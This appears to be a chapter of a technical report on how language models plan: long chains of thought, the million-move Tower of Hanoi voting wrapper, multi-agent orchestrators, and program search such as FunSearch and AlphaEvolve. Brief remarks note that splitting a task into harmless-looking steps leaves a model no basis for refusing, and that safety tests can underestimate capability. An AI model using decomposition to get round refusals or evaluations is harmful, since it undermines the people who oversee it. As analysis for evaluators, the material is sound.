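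The scoring also helps the models by accepting any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini's chain of thought often followed the familiar method of putting every block on the table first. Gemini supplied this method unaided, which is a real advance because researchers had to write a strategy into the prompt for o1-mini, but the method requires little search. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

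Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were disguised. Its chains of thought show that it consistently recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone, and never recognised the other four. If its score depended on remembering familiar domains, it should have done much worse on the ones it failed to recognise. It lost seven tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 on the others, so recognition doesn't seem to explain the result. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 relied much more on meaningful names, solving 26% and 41% fewer tasks without them.

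These scores are hard to reconcile with the direct-planning results in the 100-block experiment, where Gemini 3 Flash had fallen to 20% or lower by 30 blocks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks here, many of them far larger. Pro is the bigger model, and it received the problem in PDDL instead of English, but nobody has tested which difference matters. A low score for one model with one prompt is weak evidence about what a related model can do.

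The models also need far more computing resources. The planners typically solved a task within seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. For a problem already written in PDDL, a planner is usually the sensible choice.

### Thousands of forward passes

Gemini 3.1 Pro did all this in a single model call, but that call involved many forward passes, one for each token in its chain of thought. The chain was much longer on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. The repeated computation therefore took place inside the call, as the theory of long chains of thought would predict.

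Bohnet and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Pro solved their Blocksworld tasks, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, whether the tasks were made harder with taller towers or more goal blocks. At that rate, a 200-step plan takes about 9,400 forward passes before the model starts writing its answer, and 65,536 tokens would be enough for roughly 1,400 steps.

The steady rate suggests that the model works through the problem piece by piece. Summaries of its reasoning support this. In one, the model listed the blocks on top of a target in order and then wrote out the moves to clear them. Google releases only summaries of the chain of thought, so the evidence is indirect. The failures are also consistent with piece-by-piece work, since many came at high token counts, where the model may have been nearing its token limit.

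On these tasks, the model succeeded where conventional search struggled. Beyond about 25 goal blocks, LAMA failed or found increasingly wasteful plans. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved nothing within its 60-second limit, though more time might have helped. Bohnet and colleagues think the model's advantage came from treating each tower as a separate problem, which replaces one huge joint search with many easy ones.

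In these tests, people still set up the problems by writing the PDDL. The model proposed, judged and tracked the steps and chose what to do next, all in its own text. A safety tester who switches the reasoning off, or allows only a few thousand tokens of it, would measure a much weaker planner than the one that solved these tasks.

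## Splitting the Tower of Hanoi into a million single moves

A single slip can ruin a long plan written out in one call, and longer plans leave more room for slips. One remedy is task decomposition, in which a wrapper splits a task into smaller ones and gives each to a separate model call. In November 2025, researchers led by a team at Cognizant AI Lab used decomposition to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake, with a small OpenAI model making one move per call. The result is good evidence that a wrapper can make a model carry out a long plan reliably. It is almost no evidence about whether the model can devise such a plan, because every prompt contained a complete method for solving the puzzle.

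### The collapse on larger puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. Five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues asked reasoning models to write out the full list of moves without tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks. The models' success rates began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks and fell to about zero beyond that. Putting the solving method in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble following a procedure as well as finding one.

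A small, steady error rate would produce a similar curve. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks 0.6%. It would complete a 1,000-move task about 0.004% of the time. So the collapse doesn't necessarily mean the models suddenly lost an ability at eight disks. The real errors were less regular, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

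Lawsen (2025, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*) replied that limits on output length explained much of the failure. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. Lawsen accepted that most models failed well before this point, and suggested that they cut their answers short to save space. That would explain incomplete lists of moves, but not early wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

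Lawsen's other evidence is stronger. When he asked the models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they were highly accurate and used under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. The models evidently knew the method, probably from their training data, but failed when they had to apply it hundreds of times in a row.

### One call per move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Their wrapper makes a fresh request for every move. Each prompt contains the rules of the puzzle, the current position, the previous move and a two-part method:

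- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise (first to second, second to third, or third to first).
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

With two disks, the small disk goes to the second peg, the large disk goes to the third, and the small disk then goes on top of the large one. The same method works for any even number of disks.

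The model replies with a move and the resulting position. The wrapper copies only these two things into the next prompt, because they contain everything the next call needs. The model therefore never has to work with a long history.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which has no reasoning mode, though it wrote out some working before each answer. Meyerson and colleagues chose it after measuring several models' error rates on a sample of steps. Small models without reasoning made about as few errors per step as more advanced ones, and GPT-4.1 mini was projected to cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models.

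The wrapper threw away any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, and asked again. Very long replies usually meant the model had become confused, and about one in ten of them was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter ones. The format check also required each of the 20 disks to appear exactly once in the new position, so it did a small part of a verifier's job.

### Voting until one answer leads by *k*

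A model that makes one error per 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 errors in a million moves. The wrapper therefore puts every move to a vote. It keeps sending the same prompt until one answer, consisting of a move and the new position, has *k* more votes than any other.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, that the votes are independent, and that all the wrong votes go to a single alternative. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any series that ends with the right answer *k* ahead gives a series that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The new series has *k* more wrong votes and *k* fewer right ones, so its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times that of the original. Every series that ends in a right result can be paired with one that ends in a wrong result this way, so the overall chance of a wrong result is also ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times the chance of a right one.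 When errors are rare, the chance of a wrong result is therefore about ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*.

At 99% accuracy per vote, this gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Average votes per move | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
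| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead, *k*, by one adds about one call per move and makes errors 99 times rarer, so *k* only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues used *k* = 3, which would give a 99.9% chance of getting every move right if one call in 1,000 were wrong.

Voting works this well only because each call makes a single move. If each call made 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy per move, only about one in 23,000 lists of moves would be completely correct, and the wrapper would have to collect an enormous number of lists before the correct one took the lead.

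The full run made no errors. It needed at least three replies per move, or more than three million in total. The shortest replies in the first round were 256 tokens long, so the model must have written roughly 800 million tokens or more. An ordinary program following the same two-part method would produce the moves in seconds.

### When the votes are wrong together

The calculation fails if the model tends to make the same mistake each time it sees a particular position. Suppose the model gets one of the million moves right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. With *k* = 3, the right answer wins 23% of the time. With *k* = 10, it wins less than 2% of the time, so extra votes make the result worse. If every other move were perfect, the average error rate would be below one in a million, and a test on a random sample of moves would almost certainly miss the problem.

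Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. This rules out a strong general tendency to repeat mistakes, but the sample covered only 1% of the puzzle. In the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason. One of these, move 10,241, took 18 votes. In some replies, the model mistook the bottom disk on the third peg for the top one and illegally put disk 13 on that peg. These replies agreed on the move but wrote the new position in two different ways, so the wrapper counted them as separate answers, which split the votes for the illegal move. The right answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples.

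The method stopped working on larger versions of another puzzle because the model repeatedly got a few moves wrong. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for *n* = 12. They put a solving strategy in the prompt and asked for one move per call, with voting. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at *n* = 11, 16% at *n* = 12 and none at *n* = 13. It was nearly always right on most moves, but wrong more than half the time on a few.

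Most of those errors happened when the model copied the board. It chose a correct move but then left a checker out of a long row of identical ones, much as other models miscounted the squares in Sokoban corridors. The Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because each disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but didn't test it. If that worked, a small change by the person writing the prompt would help more than any number of votes.

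Their own remedy gives the model more context at the difficult moves. When the votes disagree, the wrapper has the model write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and tallies the answers for the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success rate to 56% at *n* = 12 and 76% at *n* = 13. It seems to work because a position that confuses the model at the start of a reply can cause no trouble in the middle of one. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started from that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and every time when it started two moves earlier. The method used about seven million tokens for the 195 moves of the largest puzzle o4-mini solved, nearly five times as many as simple voting.

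### Who planned the million moves

Meyerson and colleagues did the planning before the run began. They decided that a step was one move, defined the format for positions, and supplied a method that determines every move, so there was nothing to search for. The model read the position, applied the method and wrote out the new position, while the wrapper counted votes and passed the result to the next step. If you replaced the model with ten lines of code that applied the same method, the wrapper would succeed every time.

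Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "execution" from "insight", meaning the ideas and strategies behind a solution, and say that they studied execution. They also report that models most often suggest this same method when nobody gives them one. So GPT-4.1 mini might well have supplied the plan for this famous puzzle, but the researchers didn't ask it to.

The result weakens a common argument that models can't complete very long tasks because their errors multiply. That argument applies only when errors go uncorrected. A wrapper can correct them if someone has divided the task into steps on which the model gives the right answer clearly more often than any other. Finding such a division for an unfamiliar task may be most of the planning.

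Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety benefit, because a call that handles one tiny step has little influence and is easy to audit. But a model given only one harmless-looking step has no information about the purpose of the whole task, and so no basis for refusing it.

### Letting the model make the split

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini decide how to divide up multiplication problems. Given two numbers, the model proposed ways to break the problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the answers. The wrapper collected votes on the proposals from further calls, then repeated the process on each part. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Although the model chose the splits, schoolbooks contain many ways to split up multiplication.

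Programs that let the model divide the task became popular in 2023 with AutoGPT, an open-source wrapper in which GPT-4 broke a user's goal into tasks and worked through them in a loop. Newer systems often use an orchestrator, a model call that divides the task and hands the parts to other calls, known as subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of this kind that searches the web. Claude Opus 4 plans the research and writes instructions for several copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which search in parallel and report back. Opus 4 then decides whether to start more subagents.

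On Anthropic's internal tests, this system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working as a single agent. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the list among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed. Each company's board can be looked up independently, so the task is close to ideal for splitting.

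The comparison didn't control for computation. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, so the winning multi-agent system probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores.

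People also taught the orchestrator much about how to delegate. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions. When subagents were told only to research "the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers then wrote rules into the prompt, such as one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research. They also required each subagent's instructions to state an objective, an output format and the limits of its task. The model still splits the task, but it follows guidance that people worked out over many trials.

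In other systems, developers train this knowledge into the model. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that models had to learn how to split long documents in its wrapper, and so fine-tunes a model on worked examples. For tasks such as counting, where order doesn't matter, subagents read separate parts and other agents add up the results. If order matters, as in tracking a changing value, each subagent passes its result to the next.

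A weaker model can sometimes split a task almost as well as a stronger one. In *StructRL* (2026), a language model divides kitchen tasks into stages that researchers use to train a robot. The robot succeeded 49.1% of the time with stages written by Claude Opus 4.8, and 45.7% with stages written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. But it doesn't take much planning to divide "set up the cutting station" into putting the meat and the knife on the board.

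### Multi-agent systems on equal budgets

With computation held equal, the advantage of splitting depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, wrappers and tasks. On planning tasks where each step constrains the next, every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On web navigation, agents that coordinated without a leader did 9.2% better. Splitting a fixed amount of computation leaves less for each agent, and coordination uses some of the total. Agents that worked independently also passed many more errors into the final answer, because nothing checked their results first.

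*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent systems, giving both the same number of reasoning tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, single agents did as well or better in all three model families tested. The paper's explanation is that agents in a multi-agent system pass on summaries, and if a summary leaves out a fact, the next agent can't recover it from the summary.

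*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) found the opposite. Its multi-agent system averaged 51.5 across eight benchmarks, while the best single agent scored 42.4 with a similar budget of about 14,000 tokens. But the single agent used its extra tokens to revise its answer three times without outside feedback. Such self-critique often helps little, so one long chain of thought might have been a stronger baseline.

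Splitting a task helps partly because a model can take in only so much text at once. In the simulations of *OrchBench* (2026), multi-agent systems averaged a quality score of 0.725 when each agent could hold 16,000 tokens, compared with 0.423 for a single agent. At 128,000 tokens, the scores were 0.859 and 0.852. If real systems behave similarly, subagents will matter less for any given task as models handle longer texts, though people may also give models longer tasks.

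### Splits that give the wrong plan

A bad split can make a plan much longer than necessary, even if every subagent does its own part perfectly. Suppose an orchestrator gives each parcel in the twenty-parcel delivery to a different subagent, and each subagent returns a plan to load, drive and unload. Joined together with 19 return trips, these plans take 79 actions. Delivering all the parcels in one drive takes only 41, but no subagent can find that plan because each is given only one parcel.

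In Blocksworld, solving one part of a problem can also undo another. Suppose an orchestrator splits the goal that GPT-4 struggled with, red on yellow and yellow on blue, between two subagents. Once the first has stacked red on yellow, the second has to take red off again before it can move yellow onto blue.

Voting can't detect either mistake, since all the votes on a subtask answer the same badly chosen question and may well be unanimous. A verifier that ran the combined Blocksworld plan would detect that red was no longer on yellow, but a better order would still have to be found. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) cites failure analyses that trace many breakdowns in multi-agent systems to poor system design, agents working at cross purposes and weak checking, not only to the limits of the models.

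Subagents could avoid some of these conflicts by consulting each other as they work, but Anthropic's 2025 system didn't allow this, and its lead agent couldn't redirect them until they had finished. Anthropic advised against using such systems for work whose parts depend heavily on each other, such as most programming.

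## Program search with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, people supplied the method and the model carried it out. Program search is used to find a method that nobody has yet. A model writes or edits programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the wrapper puts the best ones into prompts for further edits. Google DeepMind used such loops to improve on long-standing results in mathematics, with FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. No single model call produced a plan for these discoveries, but recent tests suggest that the evolutionary part of the loop often adds less than one would expect from the headline results, and that people contribute a lot by setting up the problem well.

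### One turn of the loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, had the user of FunSearch supply a function that scores any candidate program and a simple program to start from. The starting program usually includes a fixed skeleton, and the model rewrites only one function inside it. The loop then works as follows:

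1. The wrapper picks two programs from its database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, and adds the first line of an unwritten version 2.
3. The model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of test inputs. The wrapper discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
5. Otherwise, the wrapper stores the program with its score and starts again.

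FunSearch splits its database into "islands", separate populations that start from the same program and develop independently, because always choosing the top scorers would soon fill the database with near-copies of one idea. Every four hours, it wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs that have the same scores on every test input, chooses a group and then picks a program from it, so that many variants that behave identically don't crowd out a single program that behaves differently.

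### Two generations of a bin-packing rule

In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin immediately. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Suppose each bin holds 10 units and no item is smaller than 3. The loop evolves only the rule that scores bins. For each item, the skeleton applies the rule to every bin with enough room, including an empty one, and puts the item in the bin with the highest score.

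The starting rule is best fit, a standard method that chooses the fullest bin with room. In this invented example, the evaluator counts the bins used on two short sequences of items:

| Program | Rule | Bins for 5, 3, 5, 7 | Bins for 3, 3, 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Use the fullest bin with room | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| First generation | Use a bin that the item fills exactly, or else a new one | 2 | 3 | 5 |
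| Second generation | Use the fullest bin with room, but avoid leaving a gap of 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Best fit puts the 3 on top of the first 5, which leaves a gap of 2 that no item can fill. The second 5 and the 7 then each need a new bin. The model's first edit fixes this by waiting for exact fits, but it does badly on the second sequence, so its total is worse than the original's. A loop that kept only the best program would delete the edit, but FunSearch would keep it, and a later prompt might show the model both rules. The model could then combine them into a rule that follows best fit unless that would leave a useless gap.

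The rules FunSearch found for the real problem use a similar idea. They put an item in a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise favor a bin that will have more space left. On four standard test sets, best fit used between 4.9% and 6.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used between 2.5% and 5.3% more. FunSearch had trained only on sequences as long as those in the smallest set, but its rule's advantage over best fit was greater on longer sequences.

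### FunSearch on the cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns the maximum size of a cap set, which is a collection of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians know this maximum only for lists of up to six entries. There are just 6,561 lists of eight entries, but far too many possible collections of them to check.

The researchers wrote a skeleton that starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. Codey, a fast code-writing model, wrote only the function that assigns priorities. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists of eight entries each, larger than any previously known for lists of that length.

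Romera-Paredes and colleagues used around a million samples from the model to get their results, and only four of 140 runs on this problem reached 512. At that rate, about 24 runs would give an even chance of at least one success. Runs succeeded more often in a related search for "admissible sets", which describe how to combine small cap sets into larger ones. For one target, 60% of runs found a full-size set.

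People also contributed to that search partway through. The first admissible set raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the winning program, they noticed that it treated certain groups of positions symmetrically. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry, which made the search space much smaller, and the bound rose to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total improvement came after the researchers noticed the symmetry.

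The researchers describe the model as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". They found that the results didn't depend much on which code model they used.

### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the loop to whole files of up to hundreds of lines. The prompt can include earlier programs, their scores and outputs, and background such as research papers. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote most of the proposals, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch, so it could spend much longer evaluating each program.

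In one test, AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Some earlier methods also needed fewer than 49, but they lack the main attraction of Strassen's approach, which is that it can be applied recursively to larger matrices.

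The model edited a standard numerical optimisation program, and that program, not the model, searched for the 48 multiplications. One of the successful programs took 15 edits, including ones that added random noise to help the search explore and a penalty that pushed its numbers towards whole and half values. AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program, but the 4×4 result came from a simple starting program.

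Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Many of the constructions it matched are probably already optimal. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as lowering the bound on a problem of Paul Erdős's from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Others were bigger, such as packing 12 hexagons into a larger one with sides of 3.942, when the previous best was 4.

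On many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that searched for better constructions. Each program received the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs that made large gains were often replaced by later ones that made fine adjustments.

### Later mathematical work and its failures

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve to a large set of mathematical problems. The system suits problems where the answer is a construction with a numerical score, and the paper doesn't present it as a general-purpose solver. The paper's best result on the second autocorrelation inequality was a highly irregular function with 50,000 steps and a score of 0.96102.

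Other researchers have since beaten that score and some of the packings. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) fixes the search method in advance, using a standard technique called basin hopping that repeatedly disturbs a solution and then improves it. The model writes only the functions that create, disturb and improve a solution. For 11 hexagons, this gave an outer side of 3.9245, compared with AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. The program also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons without further evolution, whereas the best program from an ordinary evolutionary loop produced overlapping hexagons when run on more than 11. A person then made small edits to the evolved programs, which gave three more packing records and raised the autocorrelation score to 0.96258.

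Conventional optimisation software, without a language model, had already reached 3.9249 for the 11 hexagons. AlphaEvolve's record on this problem was therefore easier to beat than the status of the previous human record might suggest.

Setting up such a search can also take a lot of expert time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it towards valid solutions. A user could easily fail at this stage, and the published success rates might not count that failure.

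### AlphaEvolve without some of its parts

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed one part of the system at a time. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary by a chip company's research group, gives the results:

- **No evolution:** when every prompt contained the starting program instead of improved ones, performance fell significantly.
- **No context:** solutions were worse without the detailed background in the prompt.
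- **Small models only:** the quality of the results fell.
- **No full-file evolution:** limiting the edits to a single function made the system less powerful.
- **No prompt evolution:** progress was slower when the system couldn't improve its own prompts alongside the programs.

The result with small models differs from FunSearch, where larger models did not improve results. A model that writes long edits from a detailed prompt has more chances to use what it knows than one that fills in a short function. AlphaEvolve's results therefore depend more on the model's ability than FunSearch's did.

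The ablation without evolution suggests that the loop is essential, but Gideoni, Tang and colleagues found that plain sampling does surprisingly well. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, they had a model write programs for nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper without showing it earlier attempts. This matched AlphaEvolve on two problems, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source successor, on eight.

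The later *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gives a less one-sided result. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A slightly more elaborate method, which generates programs in sequence and conditions new ones on earlier ones, matched or beat it on six. Both methods compared well with ShinkaEvolve at every budget tested, so extra computation doesn't explain their results. The sequential method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

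Gideoni and colleagues suggest that much of the success may be due to people formulating these problems in a way that made them easy to search. Their results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because every method used a human formulation.

Developers of evolutionary systems, however, have some evidence that the design of the loop can make a difference. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) found that favouring high-scoring parents worked better on a circle-packing problem than either random search or hill climbing. Hill climbing made quick early gains but soon levelled off. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, and beat two other open-source loops on six of nine problems with matched budgets. But beating another evolutionary loop doesn't establish that evolution was needed, particularly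 on problems where independent sampling does about as well.

Evolution probably helps most when a model is very unlikely to write a good program in one attempt but can often improve a mediocre one. It adds less when the first programs are already good. Kravatskiy and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's initial programs were competitive before any evolution, so evolution may matter less for stronger models on problems like these.

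### What happens during a run

A run's final score doesn't show whether the loop found a new method or just tuned an old one. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues investigated this in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) by examining 121 runs of four open-source systems. The runs covered five models, six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems, and each run had 100 iterations.

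Most iterations did not lead to the best final program. Traced back through its parents, that program was a median of six steps from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. The models also seem to have spent part of their effort rewriting code they had already deleted. About 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five iterations before. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since programs often contain the same short lines, but the share kept growing in 118 of the 121 runs.

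They also spent much of it adjusting numbers, such as step sizes and time limits. These were the most common edits, but structural changes were more likely to raise a program's score. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with a conventional method, Bayesian optimisation. A model identified the numbers to adjust, and the optimiser had just 24 evaluations per program. For 13 of the 15 programs they compared with the end of a run, tuning matched or beat the run's final best score. In the most extreme case, a run had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

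On the mathematical problems, the later iterations mostly did work that a conventional optimiser could do faster. The loop may still have been useful earlier, when it found the structures worth tuning.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 points where a run had set a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored about 76% as high as the original. This suggests that the breakthroughs weren't pure luck. However, the prompts already contained good programs from earlier in the run, so a new program could score fairly well without repeating the breakthrough.

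### Ten records for $28

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, used a much simpler loop, a single script of about 400 lines. The script keeps only the best program so far and prompts Claude Fable 5.1 with that program, a scoreboard and the last 12 ideas tried to write a complete replacement. The task was to pack a given number of circles, of any sizes, into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Sander reports ten new records, for numbers of circles between 101 and 114, at a cost of $27.72 in model calls. Packomania, a website that keeps such records, accepted all ten.

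Sander's log shows that the loop contributed little to these records. The starting program, a fairly standard optimiser, had already broken all ten before the loop made its first model call. Across the ten cases, the sum of the radii rose by 2.59 over the old records. The loop added about 0.59 across all 12 cases tested, so the starting program accounts for over three-quarters of the improvement. Nearly all of the loop's gain came in its first five iterations, which cost $4.96. The remaining nine cost $22.76 and added about 0.02.

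The old records for these numbers of circles were evidently weak. In the only other cases tested, 26 and 32 circles, the loop matched or came very close to the records but did not beat them.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more convincing low-cost result. The search looked for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, but without any three rows and three columns that meet only in ones. Mathematicians had proved upper limits for many grid sizes. In three open cases, the search found a grid that reached the limit, which settles the exact answer. Each case cost about $15 to $30.

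The same method gave lower bounds for 41 other open cases, but those may be far below the true answers. When Bhan and colleagues tested the loop on seven sizes with known answers, it matched only four. They also designed the scoring for this problem. The program produced two grids, and the second earned partial credit even if it broke the rule, so near misses could guide the search. Cheaper models could write the basic programs, but getting close to the limits took stronger ones.

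### Letting the model run its own experiments

In most of these systems, the model writes a program in one call and receives only its score. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts a persistent agent on each island. The agent can write and run its own tests before submitting a program for official scoring, but it never sees the official test data. The paper compares this system with the same system without the agent's own tests, and with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The figures below show the percentage of bins used above a theoretical minimum in online bin packing, averaged over five runs.

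| Model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% ($1.08) | 5.54% ($0.42) | 5.74% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% ($4.48) | 6.30% ($0.56) | 5.54% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% ($3.69) | 5.98% ($0.34) | 6.13% ($1.10) |

The experiments clearly helped, though they cost more than running the same system without them. When Peng and colleagues compared the methods at equal cost on this task, the agent that could experiment still beat the one that couldn't with all three models. It also beat OpenEvolve when using DeepSeek and Qwen, and roughly tied with it when using GLM. OpenEvolve and the agent that couldn't experiment did not differ significantly.

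In one run, the GLM agent generated 400 sequences of items and measured where best fit wasted space. Bins with gaps too small for any item accounted for 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste given its current gap, and wrote a rule that placed each item where it reduced this estimate the most. It tuned the rule on its own data before making its first submission, which cut the official excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

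The agent decided what it needed to find out and in what order, then used the results to design the rule. This is much closer to planning than FunSearch's short completions were. The wrapper still kept the archive and passed good programs between islands, but the agent took over much of the work of judging ideas and choosing what to try next.

### Who makes the discovery

In the original FunSearch, the model was given two programs and prompted to write a better one, the evaluator scored the finished result, and the wrapper selected programs by score. No part of the system planned a route to the final program. Improvements could still build up over many steps, because each one only had to score well enough to be selected again. The matrix-multiplication program that took 15 edits didn't require the model to foresee all 15. A safety test that measures how many steps ahead a model can plan would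 therefore miss what it can achieve in such a loop.

The loop still depends on edits that are far better than random. Inserting ten random keyboard characters would produce any particular ten-character change about once in 6 × 10¹⁹ attempts, while FunSearch needed about a million samples. These figures aren't directly comparable, because many different changes could help, but most random insertions would stop the program from running.

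A fairer baseline is genetic programming, an older method that makes random changes to programs using operations that a person designs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that earlier genetic programming produced bin-packing rules that matched best fit, or beat it when the rule could remember past items. FunSearch beat best fit without that memory. These experiments used different test sets, so they don't measure the model's contribution exactly. The model's main advantage is that it has learned from a lot of human code which changes make sense, so nobody has to design operations for each problem.

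People still do most of the setup. They choose the score and the skeleton, and they decide whether the loop evolves a solution, a program that builds one, or a program that searches for one. Novikov and colleagues found that different choices worked better for different problems. The hexagon results and the plain-sampling comparisons suggest that a good choice can matter as much as the evolutionary search.

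### A score that is fast and hard to game

Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three conditions under which FunSearch works best: an efficient evaluator, a score that rewards partial progress, and a skeleton with a separate part to evolve. AlphaEvolve relaxes the last condition because it can edit whole files, but it still needs an automatic evaluator.

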